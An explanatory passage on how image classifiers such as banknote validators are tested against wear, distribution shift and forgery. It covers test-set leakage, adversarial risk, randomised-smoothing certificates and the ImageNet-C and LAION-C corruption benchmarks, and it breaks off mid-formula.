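# Testing image classifiers on damaged, worn and forged inputs

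## What a clean test score measures and what it leaves out

An image classifier is a program that assigns a digital image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as five-euro note or ten-euro note, genuine or counterfeit. Cash machines, banknote counters and vending machines use classifiers to identify money, and similar software checks photographs of identity documents and the printed codes on packaging. Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of test images it puts in the right class. Accuracy on clean images is often close to 100%, but the same classifier may still fail on a soiled banknote, a photograph from an unfamiliar camera, or a forgery made to fool it. Researchers, central banks and manufacturers have developed various tests to find such failures before customers or criminals discover them.

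Schulte, Staps and Lampe (2019), in *A feasibility study of deep neural networks for the recognition of banknotes*, define a classifier as a function that takes pixel values and returns a class number between 1 and N. In most current systems the function is a deep neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with adjustable numbers (parameters), often more than a million. The network turns an image into N numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, one per class, and the classifier picks the class with the largest number. To set the parameters, a training program feeds the network a batch of correctly labelled images, measures the error in the outputs, adjusts the parameters to reduce it, and repeats this a thousand times or more. Few companies own enough labelled images to train a network from scratch, so many take one that someone else trained on a huge general collection and retrain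 only its last layers on their own pictures.

### The held-out test set

A network with that many parameters can fit its training images almost perfectly and still do badly on new ones. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe the usual safeguard: developers split their images at random, train on one part and score the network on the other. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat that score as a measurement and spell out what it measures. For n test images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, the score is the empirical error

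$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

In the simplest case ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the formula gives the share of mistakes, and accuracy is one minus that share. The developer wants to know the expected error, $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$, which is the error rate over the unlimited supply of images from which the test set is drawn. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for inferring the expected error from the score: the test data must be independent of the classifier, the images must be independent samples from one distribution, and there must be enough of them.

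Independence fails most plainly through leakage, when the same or nearly the same item appears in both the training and the test data. Two scans of one banknote, one on each side of the split, are enough. Tuning on the test images does similar damage. MLweb's *Estimating the risk with a test sample*, a short tutorial, warns that developers must keep test data out of the whole training procedure, including the choice of settings. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) works out an extreme case. An analyst generates k classifiers that guess at random between two classes, keeps those that beat 50% on a test set of n images, and combines them by majority vote. The vote is still guesswork on new images, but its accuracy on the test set can exceed 50% by an amount of the order of √(k/n). With 100 classifiers and 10,000 test images, that is ten percentage points, ignoring a constant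 factor. If the analyst had fixed all 100 classifiers before seeing any scores, the corresponding term, √((log k)/n), would be about two percentage points. Experience with public test sets has been milder than this worst case, but a manufacturer that keeps adjusting a detector against the same box of test notes is exposed to the same problem.

Sample size matters more for counterfeits than for genuine notes because testers have fewer counterfeits. A detector that rejects all 100 counterfeits in a test could still accept about 3% of counterfeits of that type. A detector with that error rate would make no mistakes in 100 independent trials about one time in twenty.

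Collecting more images or enforcing stricter hygiene doesn't remove the requirement that the training and test images come from a single distribution. A random split almost guarantees that they resemble each other, because they share the same camera, the same months of collection and the same person deciding what to leave out. From here on, clean accuracy means the share of correct answers on undamaged test images from the same source as the training images. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* states that generalisation in the ordinary sense is "decidedly *not* about doing well on data from other sources." Schulte and colleagues reached 100.00% on euro notes, for instance, but they scored only notes that the existing software in the field had already recognised.

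A classifier can score well on held-out pictures without learning the feature it was meant to learn, as a toy experiment by Geirhos and colleagues shows. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with stars always in the top right or bottom left of the picture and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on held-out pictures that followed the same pattern. When the experimenters broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned position rather than shape. Position, shape and the number of white pixels all solve the held-out test, so no number of held-out pictures could have revealed which rule the network was using. Geirhos and colleagues call such rules shortcuts. They cite a serious case in which a network for detecting pneumonia on X-rays had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the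 scan, and did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. Similarly, if a laboratory scans genuine banknotes on one machine and counterfeits on another, a network can get a perfect test score by using scanner noise to separate them.

### Wear, shift and forgery

Distribution shift means any difference between the images on which developers trained and tested a classifier and those it receives in use. A replacement camera or a new series of notes can cause it. For paper money, the most common cause is probably wear, meaning physical change through use, such as soiling, creases, tears and faded ink. Researchers often imitate wear with corruption, which is damage that a program applies to an image (noise, blur, compression) at a set severity. Fitness, meaning whether a note is in good enough condition to go back into circulation, is separate from authenticity, so a machine may correctly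 classify a worn note as both authentic and unfit.

Dirt gets on an object by accident, but a forger acts deliberately and can keep changing the object until the classifier gives the answer the forger wants. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses the term evasion attack for altering an input to a working classifier in order to change its output. The altered input, which stays close to the original, is called an adversarial example. A counterfeit printed from scratch need not be an adversarial example in this narrow sense, but its maker has the same purpose. Testers therefore write down a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, may change and may try. NIST separates white-box attackers, who have full knowledge of the system, from black-box attackers, who have little or none and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. A counterfeiter who feeds trial notes into a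 vending machine is a black-box attacker. Few criminals will ever have white-box knowledge, but testers should still consider white-box attacks, mainly because, as NIST explains, they show how the system holds up against a worst-case adversary.

The arithmetic of the two kinds of test differs accordingly. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define robustness to corruption as an average,

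$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[\mathbb{P}(f(c(x)) = y)\right]$$

where c is a kind of damage and C approximates how often each kind occurs in the world. Against it they set a common formulation of robustness to attack, which is a minimum:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} \mathbb{P}(f(x + \delta) = y)$$

Here δ is a change to the pixels and b is a small upper limit on its size. In practice the attacker usually picks a separate δ for each image. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier still gets right after the strongest attack tried within the threat model.

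An average error rate works for wear because stains occur independently of the classifier's weak points. If one note in 10,000 has a stain that causes an error, that stain causes one error per 10,000 notes. The same calculation is badly misleading for forgery. Suppose one counterfeit design in 10,000 would get past the machine. Whoever finds that design will print thousands of copies and drop the rest, so its rarity among possible designs offers no protection. The tester has to search for it, as a forger would.

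Both methods can mislead. An average depends on how its inputs are weighted, so a figure from mostly crisp notes is a poor guide to a country where small denominations circulate until they fall apart. For distribution shift in general, the tester has to know which cameras or lighting to sample. A search that finds nothing may have missed inputs that a better attack would find, so robust accuracy can overstate how well a classifier would hold up. One result also can't substitute for the other. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) cites earlier experiments as evidence that robustness to random damage and robustness to attack do not necessarily transfer to each other.

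### Genuine or counterfeit

Much of what researchers know about classifiers comes from object recognition, especially from ImageNet, an image collection best known for a contest in which programs choose among 1,000 classes. Identifying a banknote's denomination is a smaller problem of the same type. Deciding whether the note is genuine is a different task, and machines usually do it separately. *A Survey on Banknote Recognition Methods by Various Sensors* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2017) describes a typical sequence in which the machine identifies the denomination, then checks for counterfeits using features specific to that denomination, and finally checks fitness.

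Verification is difficult even though it has only two possible answers rather than 1,000, because the "counterfeit" class has no fixed definition. Genuine ten-euro notes of one series share a design and exist in enormous numbers, but any laboratory has few counterfeits, and next year's will differ from this year's. *One-class classification* (Khan and Madden, 2014) reviews methods for cases where the negative class is "either absent, poorly sampled or not well defined." These methods learn a boundary around the positive class alone.

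*Currency validation*, a patent from the cash-machine maker NCR, applies the idea to banknotes. According to the patent, older validators needed representative samples of both genuine and counterfeit notes, and experts could take several weeks to prepare the templates. In one version of NCR's alternative, the machine photographs a set of genuine notes through four light sensors, cuts each image into segments, and records six differences in brightness per segment, one for each pair of sensors. It then measures how far a new note's values lie from the average of the reference notes, relative to the spread of the reference values, and rejects any segment that lies too far out. The designer sets the cut-off so that a chosen fraction of genuine samples, say 1%, falls beyond it. *Banknote Validation* (2008), another patent document, also describes a validator that can be built without examples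 of counterfeits.

The designer can set that 1% using genuine notes alone, but can't use them to work out how many counterfeits will fall inside the boundary. A verifier therefore needs two error rates, one for false acceptances (forgeries classified as genuine) and one for false rejections (genuine items not accepted). Raising the decision threshold, the score above which the machine accepts an item, reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. NCR presents this trade-off as a convenience for banks, which can choose how many counterfeits to let in and how many valid notes to turn away. Plain accuracy combines both kinds of error, so if ten notes in 10,000 are counterfeit, a machine that accepts everything is 99.9% accurate.

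People feed machines cheques, casino tickets, foreign money and two notes stuck together, and a classifier that can't decline will assign each of these to one of its classes. A reject class is an extra output that lets it decline. Schulte and colleagues output class 0, their reject class, when the largest of the network's numbers does not exceed a threshold. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) distinguishes novelty rejection, for inputs too unlike the training data, from ambiguity rejection, for inputs in regions where the model cannot be trusted to reproduce the true relation between input and class. The banknote systems in the survey by Lee and colleagues include a check for each. One refuses an input that is too far from even its best-matching class, as a casino ticket might be, and the other refuses an input whose best and second-best matches are too close to separate.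 A stricter threshold rejects more inputs of every kind, and *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) recommends plotting the error rate against the reject rate to see how much error the extra rejections remove.

### A worked example with worn notes and counterfeits

A hypothetical machine gives every banknote an authenticity score and accepts the note if the score exceeds a threshold. Scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with standard deviation 1, centered on 3 for new genuine notes, 2 for worn genuine notes and -1 for counterfeits.

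The manufacturer sets the threshold so that 1% of new notes are falsely rejected. On a normal curve, 1% of values lie more than 2.326 standard deviations below the mean, so the threshold is 3 - 2.326 = 0.674. This is only 1.326 standard deviations below the mean for worn notes, so 9.2% of them fail. It is 1.674 standard deviations above the mean for counterfeits, so 4.7% of them pass. Customers with old notes complain, and the operator lowers the threshold to 2 - 2.326 = -0.326, where only 1% of worn notes fail.

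| Threshold | New notes rejected | Worn notes rejected | Counterfeits accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.674 | 1.0% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| -0.326 | 0.04% | 1.0% | 25.0% |

A test on genuine notes alone would record lowering the threshold from 0.674 to -0.326 as an improvement on every measure, even though the share of counterfeits accepted rises from about one in 21 to one in four. Separate tests for counterfeits and wear would be misleading if the laboratory ran the first at 0.674 and the second at -0.326. The certificates could then show that the machine accepts 4.7% of counterfeits and rejects 1% of worn notes, although no single threshold achieves both rates. Worn notes and counterfeits therefore have to be tested on the same machine at the same threshold.

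No threshold can hold both false rejection of worn notes and false acceptance at 1% on this machine, because the two means would have to lie 4.65 standard deviations apart and they lie only 3 apart. Better sensors might widen the gap. A reject class could also help, if the machine accepted notes scoring above 0.674, treated those below -0.326 as suspect, and sent the rest to a person, who would receive 8.2% of all worn notes and 20.3% of counterfeits. Those worn notes would still count as false rejections, since the machine did not accept them, but their owners would probably get their money.

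All of these figures assume that the counterfeits' mean score stays at -1. If a forger improved the design until its mean score reached 1, the machine would accept 63% of the forger's notes at the higher threshold and 91% at the lower one. A tester who used equal numbers of notes from nine old designs and the improved one would report an average false acceptance rate of 10.5% at the higher threshold, but the forger would have no reason to print the old ones.

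## What theory says about errors near correctly classified images

The expected error $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$, also called the ordinary risk, counts mistakes on images as they come from the source. For attacks, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, replace the error on each image with the worst error anywhere near it. The result is the adversarial risk,

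$$R_\varepsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \ell(f(X+\delta), Y)\right]$$

where δ is a change to the image and ε is the largest size allowed. In this section pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a colour image has three values per pixel. Researchers mostly measure the size of a change in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

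Adversarial risk can't be lower than ordinary risk, because δ = 0 is always allowed, but it can be far higher. A classifier can be right on every image the source can produce, yet wrong at some point the source never produces next to each of those images. Its ordinary risk is then 0 and its adversarial risk is 1. Real networks can come close to this. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, trained a network in the usual way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It scored 93.81% on clean test images and 0.00% once an attack could change each value by up to 0.031, about 8 of the 255 brightness levels.

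### From noise to the nearest error

Nobody can check every point around an image, but a tester can sample the neighbourhood by adding Gaussian noise, which is an independent random amount with standard deviation σ on every value. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, connect the error rate on such copies to the distance of the nearest error. Suppose that the errors fill a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, and that the classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong. Then the nearest error lies at ℓ2 distance

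$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below t, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. The derivation is short. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and it has standard deviation σ however many pixels the image has. A copy crosses the boundary when that part exceeds d, which happens with probability Φ(−d/σ). Setting this equal to μ and solving for d gives the formula.

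With an error rate of μ = 0.01 under noise of σ = 0.1, the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.326 = 0.23 away. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a typical noisy copy lies σ√150,528 = 38.8 away, about 167 times as far. Random noise is spread over 150,528 directions, almost all of them harmless, whereas an attacker can put the whole change into one. A 1% error rate under heavy noise therefore implies that a change too small to see can cause an error. Moving the nearest error to a distance of 1.0 at the same σ would require an error rate of about 10⁻²³.

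The decision boundary of a neural network isn't flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassifies 1% of noisy copies, then used an attack to search for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the predicted line. The search gives only an upper limit on the distance, since a better attack might find a closer error.

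The half-space assumption can place the nearest error too far from an image or too close to it. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the distance to a "miniature poodle" error, predicted from the share of noisy copies given that label, was 0.246. An attack aimed at that label found an error at 0.189, but an attack free to aim at any label found one at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. The assumption failed the other way for a network trained to resist small changes to the handwritten digits in MNIST. The network had apparently learned to round each pixel to black or white, which removes small changes but does nothing against large ones. Its accuracy under Gaussian noise was 78.2%, against 96.9% for an ordinary network. A high error rate in noise is therefore a warning, but a low one doesn't rule out a thin region of errors close to the image.

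The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality limits the typical distance from noisy copies of an image to the nearest error, whatever the shape of the error region, but it doesn't cover the clean original. If a fraction μ of copies with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ are misclassified, the median distance from a copy to its nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For example, if 1% of copies fail at σ = 0.1, at least half of all copies lie within 0.23 of an error.

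### Whether accuracy and robustness conflict

The obvious remedy for errors this close is to train on them. Adversarial training searches for the worst δ for each training image and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error there. It usually lowers accuracy on clean images somewhat, and researchers disagree about whether this drop is avoidable.

Tsipras and colleagues use an artificial task to argue that making a classifier robust to small changes can unavoidably lower its ordinary accuracy. Each item has a label of +1 or −1 with equal chance. One strong feature matches the label 95% of the time. Each of d weak features is drawn from a normal curve with standard deviation 1, centred on η times the label. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, each weak feature alone predicts the label poorly, but their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01 and is centred three standard deviations on the correct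 side of zero. A classifier that uses the average is right 99.87% of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 against the label leaves the average centred three standard deviations on the wrong side, and accuracy falls to 0.13%.

A cleverer classifier cannot avoid this. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of cases, and a classifier that is 99% accurate overall can fail in at most a fifth of them, so when the features disagree in this way it must usually follow the weak ones. The attacker can make the other 95% of items look exactly like those cases. Robust accuracy is then at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. In general, a classifier with error rate δ on clean inputs has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1−p), where p is the reliability of the strong feature. A classifier that ignores the weak features has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. A banknote version might have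 one security thread that the sensor misreads on 5% of notes, plus thousands of faint differences in print texture.

Yang and colleagues reply that real image classes don't overlap as the classes in this task do. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest one of a different class. In CIFAR-10 the smallest such distance was 0.212, against a usual attack size of 0.031. In a subset of ImageNet it was 0.180 against 0.005, after they removed a few duplicated or very noisy images. When classes are at least 2r apart, an accurate and robust classifier must exist, namely one that assigns each image to the class with the closest possible member. An attacker who moves an image by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from every other. They think the loss comes from training methods that generalise badly. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training produced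 a network whose robust accuracy was about 50 percentage points higher on training images than on test images.

The reply shows that a good classifier exists, not that anyone can train it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and ordinary learning reaches 100% clean accuracy, and argues that learning the robust one takes more data. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, for data drawn from overlapping normal distributions, adversarial training leaves a fixed loss of clean accuracy even with infinite samples, except in one special case. However, *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) recounts a proof that, as ε shrinks to zero, adversarial training approaches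 a classifier that has the shortest boundary between classes among those with the lowest possible ordinary risk.

So the conflict depends largely on how far apart the classes are compared with ε, which probably differs between the two banknote tasks. Five-euro and ten-euro notes have different designs and colours, much like the object classes that Yang and colleagues measured. Genuine and counterfeit notes of one denomination are close together because counterfeiters try to match the real note, and a better counterfeiter will bring them closer. An infrared or magnetic sensor may separate them again, which no training method can do.

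*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a compromise called probabilistic robustness, which requires a classifier to be right for most changes within ε rather than all of them. This eases the trade-off, but like an average error rate, it is better suited to worn inputs than to forged ones.

### Proofs of robustness by smoothing

A certificate, unlike a failed attack, is a proof that no change up to a stated size alters the answer. The most widely used method for large networks is randomised smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the standard guarantee. It starts from any base classifier f and builds a new classifier g that makes many noisy copies of an image, runs f on each, and returns the most common answer. If f gives the top class with probability at least p_A and every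 other class with probability at most p_B, then g's answer is constant within an ℓ2 distance of

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

For p_A = 0.99, p_B = 0.01 and σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) = 1.16.

With two classes this is the formula of Ford and colleagues again, but here the half-space is the worst case. Cohen and colleagues show that, among all base classifiers that give the top class with probability p_A, one whose errors fill a half-space loses its majority soonest as an attacker shifts the image. Shifting the image by a distance s lowers that classifier's top-class probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ), which reaches one half at s = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Any other f does at least as well, so the guarantee holds without assumptions about the network. However, it applies to g and does not protect a machine that runs f alone.

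Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture. Prediction without a certificate needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds. That is still slow for a machine that counts several notes a second, though newer hardware would help. A certificate also shows only that the answer stays the same under small changes, not that it is correct. If g accepts a counterfeit, the certificate may guarantee that it also accepts every slightly altered version. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that are both correctly classified and certified to a given radius.

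Certified accuracy has risen considerably since 2019, mainly because researchers now clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, before classifying it. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports figures for this method and adds a second smoothed network that sets the noise level σ separately for each image. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids sampling, and therefore sampling error, by using a network whose outputs can't change faster than its input. The top class's lead over its rivals then directly gives a safe radius.

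| Method | Clean accuracy on ImageNet | Certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | 57% | 37% |
| Smoothing after denoising, fixed σ = 0.5, reported by Sun and colleagues | 74.4% | 52.4% |
| Smoothing after denoising, σ chosen per image, Sun and colleagues | 74.0% | 48.0% |
| Network with limited rate of change, Hu and colleagues | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Choosing σ per image didn't beat the fixed value at radius 1.0, but at radius 2.0 it certified 17.0% of images, while fixed σ = 0.5 certified none. Another paper, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), replaces much of the sampling with a formula and certifies images nearly ten times faster.

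### Why the certified ball contains no worn or forged notes

A radius of 1.16 is tiny compared with the changes made by physical damage or forgery, though it is about five times the distance to an error at 0.23. In a scan of 224 by 224 pixels, brightening the whole picture by one of the 255 levels moves it 1.52 away, which is outside the ball. A crease two pixels wide from top to bottom, 50 levels darker than the paper, moves it 7.2, and a stain that darkens a twentieth of the note by 30 levels moves it 10.2. A very good reprint, with every value off by only 5 levels, is 7.6 away from the original.

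A larger radius wouldn't solve the problem. In this example, the counterfeit is closer to the clean genuine note than the stained genuine note is, so a ball large enough to include the stained note also includes the counterfeit. A classifier that gives the same answer throughout that ball would have to accept both. Pixel distance doesn't reflect whether a change matters. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats the ball as a threat model, not as a full account of which images look alike.

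Most errors inside such a ball may also be pictures that no camera would take. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) studied an artificial visual task with a known true boundary between the classes. Attacks found errors almost everywhere. Restricting the attacks to images that the task could produce removed 90% of the errors, and the rest tended to lie near the true boundary, where people also struggle. For currency, good counterfeits would lie near that boundary.

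Some newer certificates therefore cover more natural changes. For models that link images to text, *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a written description to define a change and certifies how far it can go before the model's answer changes. Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, learn the changes from data. They find the 500 images most similar to the one under test, measure the directions in which those images vary, and add more noise along the directions that vary most. The certified region is then an ellipsoid instead of a ball. On a smile-detection task with σ = 0.5, certified accuracy was 92%, against 45% for ordinary smoothing. However, the two regions differ in shape and size, so the percentages don't measure resistance to the same changes.

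If a laboratory applied this method to banknotes, the ellipsoid would stretch towards soiling only if the collection contained soiled notes. Even then, it would cover only combinations of variations already in the collection, so a counterfeit made with a new printing process could fall outside it.

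## Benchmarks of artificial image damage

Certificates can't cover changes as large as a stain on a banknote or a bad photograph of one, so testers go back to counting the classifier's mistakes. The easiest way to get damaged test images is to corrupt clean ones with a program and run the classifier on both versions. Because the two versions differ only in the added damage, any change in the answer comes from that damage, and the tester can increase it until the classifier fails. Testers can rarely isolate one kind of damage on real notes, since a note that has spent two years in wallets is usually both soiled and creased.

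### How ImageNet-C works

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C, the benchmark that most later work copies or criticises. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, at five severities each, to ImageNet's validation images, which makes 75 damaged versions of every image.

| Family | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise (random variation in the light itself), impulse noise (scattered wrong pixels) |
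| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

The program adds random variation where possible, so no two pictures get the same fog. The types of damage aren't quite perfectly isolated, because the files are lightly compressed JPEGs and even the "noise" images have a little compression damage.

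Under the rules, developers should not train on the 15 test corruptions, and should disclose it if they do. A network trained on them could score well without being able to handle damage that nobody had anticipated. In earlier experiments, training a network on one type of blur was not enough to make it cope with other types. Developers may train on other distortions, and the benchmark provides four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for adjusting their settings.

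Some corruptions are harder than others, so the scoring divides each classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If $\bar{E}_c(f)$ is the share of images that classifier f gets wrong under corruption c, averaged over the five severities, its corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c(f) = \frac{\bar{E}_c(f)}{\bar{E}_c(\text{AlexNet})}$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 corruptions, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. A second measure, the relative corruption error, counts only the errors that the damage adds:

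$$\text{Relative CE}_c(f) = \frac{\bar{E}_c(f) - E_{\text{clean}}(f)}{\bar{E}_c(\text{AlexNet}) - E_{\text{clean}}(\text{AlexNet})}$$

ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from 2015, makes fewer errors than AlexNet on images with Gaussian noise, but the noise raises its error rate slightly more. AlexNet gets 43.5% of clean images wrong and 88.6% of noisy ones, averaged over the five severities. ResNet-50 gets 23.9% of clean images wrong and has a corruption error of 80, so its average error on noisy images is 0.80 × 88.6 = 70.9%. Noise therefore adds 47.0 percentage points to ResNet-50's error and 45.1 to AlexNet's. The ratio of these increases is 1.04, which gives ResNet-50 a relative corruption error of 104.

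An mCE can't be converted into failures per thousand images in use, because it weights all 15 kinds of damage equally, however often each occurs. A classifier in a vending machine that is never exposed to snow, for example, would need a different average. Dividing by AlexNet's errors also shifts the weights. AlexNet's average error is 56.5% under brightness changes and 92.3% under impulse noise, so one extra percentage point of error raises the brightness score by 1.8 points but the impulse noise score by only 1.1.

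### The first results

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

Networks had improved steadily on mCE since 2012. Relative mCE suggested that most of the improvement up to ResNet-50 came from higher accuracy on clean images, and Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet. Larger, newer networks such as ResNeXt-101 did better on both measures.

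Running a standard noise-removal filter on the images before ResNet-50 classified them raised its mean corruption error (mCE) from 76.7 to 82.1. The researchers think the filter stripped fine detail from images that had other kinds of damage. Cleaning up banknote scans before an authenticity check probably carries the same risk, since the check relies partly on fine print.

A companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, measures stability. It contains short sequences in which a picture changes slightly from frame to frame, and the tester counts how often the classifier's answer changes between neighbouring frames. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, changed its answer 15.6% of the time as a picture slowly changed size. The tester doesn't need correct labels, so an operator could do something similar by feeding the same note through a machine repeatedly.

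### Training on damage that resembles the test

Researchers soon cut the errors on ImageNet-C through data augmentation, or training on randomly altered copies of the training images. AugMix blends several altered copies of a picture into one, and Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches. The developers kept to the training ban by leaving out the 15 test corruptions. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) showed that this precaution isn't enough. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, networks trained only on geometric changes improved on motion blur, because overlaid copies of a shifted picture look like a blur. Training on colour changes brought no such gain.

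To measure resemblance, they passed images through an ordinarily trained network and recorded how a transformation t shifts the values in its last hidden layer. The average shift is f(t). The distance between an augmentation scheme and a corruption is then

$$d = \min_{a \in A} \left\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}\left[f(c)\right] \right\|$$

where A is a large sample of alterations from the scheme and the expectation runs over random instances of the corruption. They took the minimum because a few similar examples go a long way. When they mixed impulse noise and motion blur in training, errors on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. Over 512 augmentation schemes, a smaller distance went with a lower error, and the rank correlation exceeded 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions.

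They then wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that an ordinary network had about the same error rate on both collections. The figures below are average error rates for ResNet-50, not divided by AlexNet's. DeepAugment, which alters a picture by changing another network's internal representation of it, used somewhat different training settings.

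| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on dissimilar corruptions | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | | |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 points | 9.4 points |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix look equally good on ImageNet-C, but on the new collection of dissimilar corruptions Patch Gaussian lost nearly all of its gain, while AugMix kept more than half. Five networks that didn't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent drop on the new collection, which suggests that it isn't simply harder. The best combination cut errors by 31 points on one kind of patterned noise but by only about two on a corruption called inverse sparkles.

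This is leakage at the level of damage types instead of images. Mintun and colleagues suggest treating corruptions as data, with separate sets for training, tuning and testing that don't resemble one another. A manufacturer that trains a detector on simulated stains and then tests it on stains from the same program would learn very little about how it handles other stains. The advice still matters because augmentation remains a dominant approach, according to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026). By 2021, studies had reached conflicting answers about whether the gains carry over to naturally different photographs.

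### Web-scale training and LAION-C

A training ban works only if developers know what is in their training data. Many current models learn from hundreds of millions of images collected from the web, where blurred and heavily compressed images are common. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched one such public collection, LAION-400M, and easily found images resembling the corruptions in ImageNet-C. The ban can therefore fail even when developers follow it, and a high score may mean either that a model copes well with new damage or that it saw similar damage in training.

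Their replacement uses six distortions so artificial that they should be rare even on the web:

- Mosaic rebuilds the picture from small tiles, each a different photograph of similar colour.
- Glitched shifts blocks of the image sideways and separates the colour channels.
- Vertical Lines redraws the picture as short, bent line segments.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with overlapping squares, circles and stars.
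- Stickers covers it with patches from other photographs.
- Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate cells of a grid.

As a check, Li and colleagues used a network's internal features to compute a standard distance between image collections. LAION-C was about 70 from the web collection, and ImageNet-C was about 40. The team also reduced the task to 16 broad classes, such as dog or boat, so that people could take the test. Nineteen students completed a total of 11,400 trials in a darkened cabin, with 2.5 seconds to view each picture and two more to click on an answer.

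| Classifier | All six distortions | Mosaic | Luminance Checkerboard | Geometric Shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G, large web-trained vision model | 67.5% | 48.8% | 97.2% | 81.0% |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet only | 19.9% | 28.0% | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 42.8% | 80.1% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2% | 34.9% | 84.4% | 60.9% |
| Best person | 55.2% | 58.0% | 63.4% | 40.4% |
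| Average person | 47.0% | 50.8% | 53.1% | 34.3% |

The best vision models beat the best person overall, reversing findings from a few years earlier. People still beat the models on mosaics, and more time might have improved their results on everything. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and their makers have long since replaced them.

The models don't win by seeing as people do. Li and colleagues measured how far people and models make mistakes on the same pictures, using

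$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

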